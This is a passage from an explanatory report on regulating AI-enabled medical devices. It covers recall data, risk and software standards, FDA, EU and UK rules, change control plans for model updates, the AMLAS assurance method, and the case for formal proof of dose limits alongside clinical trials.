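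The survival analysis in the same paper deals with that problem by accounting for how long the researchers could follow each device. An estimated 96.6% of devices go one year without a recall, 93.5% go three years and 91.8% go five. The share falls by 3.4 percentage points in the first year, about 1.6 a year over the next two and under 1 a year after that, so recalls do seem to cluster early. However, the paper has no matching curve for devices without AI.

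Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require tests on people. Lee and colleagues recommend requiring such tests or issuing clearances that lapse unless confirming data arrive.

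The study can't show that testing would have prevented the recalls, because a careful manufacturer may both run more trials and write better software. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which may partly reflect how widely those companies sell their products and how closely they track complaints. The researchers relied on published summaries, so they counted a device as unvalidated if its manufacturer tested it but didn't report the tests. The categories of recall causes also don't separate faults in the learned component from other faults, so a scanner with a learned image filter would be counted even if the fault was in its power supply.

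### What manufacturers have to do before approval

Makers of learned devices mostly follow the same standards as makers of other medical software. ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management, requires them to list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, reduce the risks and check that the measures work. They must also keep collecting information after the product goes on sale. Under the standard, a safer design or a built-in protection takes priority over a warning in the manual, so a verified dose limit fits it well.

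IEC 62304, which covers the software life cycle, sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could do. Class C, for possible death or serious injury, needs the most detailed design and checking. Parts of a system can have different classes if the manufacturer shows that one can't interfere with another. A learned recommender behind a verified limit might therefore go into a lower class than the limit. But the manufacturer would have to isolate the two from each other, which the GlucOS researchers had trouble doing on an iPhone.

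In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data, test it on independent data and report results for different groups of patients. It also asks how people use the output, which may matter most for a system like TruDi because surgeons could misread an accurate display and injure a patient.

The FDA created a separate rule for automated insulin controllers when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ in 2019. Manufacturers have to supply clinical data, show that people can use the controller safely and make sure it communicates reliably with the glucose monitor and the pump. A companion rule for the glucose monitors sets numerical targets, including that more than 87% of readings across the whole range must be within 20% of the true value.

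That target is much looser than the 10% limit on every reading assumed in the GlucOS proof. A monitor could meet the FDA's target with nearly 13% of its readings off by more than 20%, or about 37 of the 288 readings in a day. Real monitors may be much more accurate, and the FDA has further targets for low and high glucose. Still, an engineer can't take FDA authorisation of a sensor as evidence for the assumption in the proof.

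None of these standards or rules requires formal proof. They leave the choice of verification methods largely to manufacturers, so manufacturers can include a proof in a submission as supporting evidence, as happened with the infant dialysis machine, but it wouldn't replace the clinical data.

### When advice counts as a device

Software that only gives advice may be exempt from these rules. Under a 2016 US law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and its recommendations must be for health professionals. Those professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

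The metformin function from the previous section could qualify if it showed a doctor the eGFR, the date of the test and the rule it applied. PEPPER wouldn't, because it advises patients and uses a sensor signal. A language model that recommends a treatment and then writes a plausible explanation is harder to classify, since the explanation may not be the real basis for the recommendation.

British rules leave a similar gap. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes recent guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, under which products that only transcribe or summarise consultations, or draft letters for a clinician to review, are not regulated as medical devices. But if such a summary left out the latest kidney result, even a regulated, verified metformin function could give the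 wrong answer because of the unregulated product's mistake.

### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, although some older products can stay on the market under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or above. It is in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Closed-loop systems that measure and treat, such as automated insulin delivery, are also in class III. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art and verify and validate it, but the regulation doesn't require formal proof.

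The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system is "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. Its maker must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't require formal proof either. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

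The European Commission has been consulting on which systems count as high-risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe responded that devices combining rule-based and AI functions could face legal uncertainty. A device with a learned recommender inside a verified limit is one example. If the whole product counts as AI, a manufacturer may gain little legally from keeping the recommender and the limit separate, even though the proof depends on that separation.

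### Updates to a learned model after approval

Retraining a model changes what the device does, and a regulator can't sensibly repeat the full review every month. The usual solution is a predetermined change control plan. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) describe it as a manufacturer's plan that specifies certain modifications in advance, along with the methods for making and controlling them and an assessment of their effects. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. US law has allowed this since the end of 2022, and the FDA has published guidance for AI-enabled devices.

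A plan that limits how far performance can fall has to measure the fall from the version the regulator originally authorised, just as limits on a self-adjusting carbohydrate ratio need a fixed reference point. Suppose a model detects 95% of tumours, and the plan instead allows a new version if its detection rate is at most 2 percentage points below that of the version it replaces. Five updates could lower the rate to 85% even if each one complied with the plan.

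Repeated testing can also let an unacceptable model through. If each such model has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test by luck, and the manufacturer tries 20 of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

A plan could keep the proof of a dose limit valid by forbidding updates from changing the limit's code. For a glucose predictor like M3, the plan could require checking the signs of the weights before each release. These requirements would rule out particular kinds of harm in every version, though neither would show that the new model gives better advice.

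### The UK Commission and the AI Airlock

The UK is about to rewrite its rules. The MHRA set up an independent National Commission in September 2025, and the Commission published 44 recommendations a year later. The Commission collected evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

The Commission recommends staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation once it had performed well with real patients. Monitoring would continue while the device was in use, and anyone could look up a product's safety record, including adverse incidents. For a device like TruDi, a public record would be much more informative if it also included the number of operations performed with the device.

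HTN reports that the Commission also found that many manufacturers put their own AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class, which leaves the regulator knowing little about their risks. The Commission wants closer oversight of some of these products and fines for companies that break the law. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* adds that Recommendation 6 calls for change control plans that cover adaptive devices, with limits on the changes the plans permit.

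The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but this does not change the law yet. The law firm Burges Salmon says in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) that the MHRA plans to publish draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026. A consultation on how to classify software and a detailed timetable for the rest should follow by spring 2027.

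The MHRA has been trying out its rules on real products in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where it works through problems with developers. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, which is not formal guidance, covers seven case studies. One theme was how to decide when an update is a "significant change". The AI and Digital Regulations Service's blog post *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* concludes that change plans will need to define tightly which updates they cover and which need a new submission. Applications for a third phase opened in October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

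The "tight definitions" and "guardrails" in the MHRA's summary of the Commission's recommendations are close to what a formal specification provides, although the summary doesn't mention mathematical proof. A program can check a requirement such as "the detection rate stays within 2 points of the authorised version", but people can disagree about what "no significant loss of performance" means.

### The York method for assurance cases

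Bagheri and colleagues' assurance case for an artificial pancreas was missing some of the evidence it needed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York for deciding what evidence manufacturers should collect and where it goes in the argument. The method has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the written argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

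For the artery warning, the engineers would start with the hazard that a surgeon damages an artery the software has misplaced. They would translate this into a requirement on the learned part, perhaps that no point on the real artery lies more than 1 mm from the outline. Hawkins and colleagues do the same for a self-driving car, turning "identify pedestrians in their correct position" into a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The engineers would then collect scans that cover the relevant variety of patients, including people whose anatomy has changed after earlier surgery. They would train the model, verify it on scans its developers had never seen, and then test it inside the complete navigation system.

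AMLAS also considers the rest of the system around the model. Engineers can require less evidence for a learned component if one that doesn't learn backs it up. They can also count human checks, but must allow for people's tendency to trust machines too much. With a dose limit, a manufacturer would have to show less about an insulin recommender. TruDi has no equivalent, and a surgeon who needs the display because the artery is hidden can do little to check it.

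Every safety requirement needs verification by testing, formal proof or both. Engineers who choose proof must justify that the formal property captures what the requirement means, and that the mathematical model represents the trained model. Hawkins and colleagues are wary of results that don't translate into anything practical. They point out that a proof that an image classifier gives the same answer when no pixel changes by more than 0.06 shows little about how it performs in the rain.

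The method deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it suits an artery detector better than a recommender that keeps learning from a patient's meals. It assumes the safety requirements for the whole system are already set. It is also academic guidance with no legal force, so a manufacturer who follows it still has to satisfy the regulator.

### Clinical evidence, monitoring and proof

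Regulators have good reasons to put clinical evidence first. Only testing on patients can show whether a device helps them, and many failures come from things nobody thought to specify, such as a hospital using a different scanner or surgeons misreading the display. Neil Lawrence, who led the Commission's technology group, says in the MHRA's announcement that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and change after release, so a single approval isn't enough. A proof of the wrong property would also do harm if it persuaded a regulator to accept a smaller trial.

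But clinical evidence is poor at finding rare failures. If a failure doesn't occur in n independent uses, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. PEPPER made 14,723 mealtime dose recommendations in its trial. Even if none had been ten times too large and each counted as an independent test, an error of that size could still happen as often as once in 4,900 recommendations. For someone who takes four boluses a day, that is about once every 3.4 years, and a single such error could be fatal.

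Monitoring reaches more people, but it detects a failure only after someone has encountered it. It also depends on the kind of reports that make TruDi so hard to judge, and on people to read them. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency has lost key staff and is struggling to keep up with the AI devices awaiting review. It has authorised at least 1,357 AI devices so far.

A proof that no dose exceeds a limit covers every case, including the one in 4,900, and costs little for software as small as the verified part of GlucOS. Regulators have strong reason to ask for such a proof alongside the trial for insulin pumps and other devices with an output that software can limit. They could start with the change control plan, where a manufacturer already has to state what no update may alter. For a navigation system, a proof would mostly give assurance about the warnings. Its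 makers would do better to spend the money on measuring position errors in real operations and publishing them with the number of operations.
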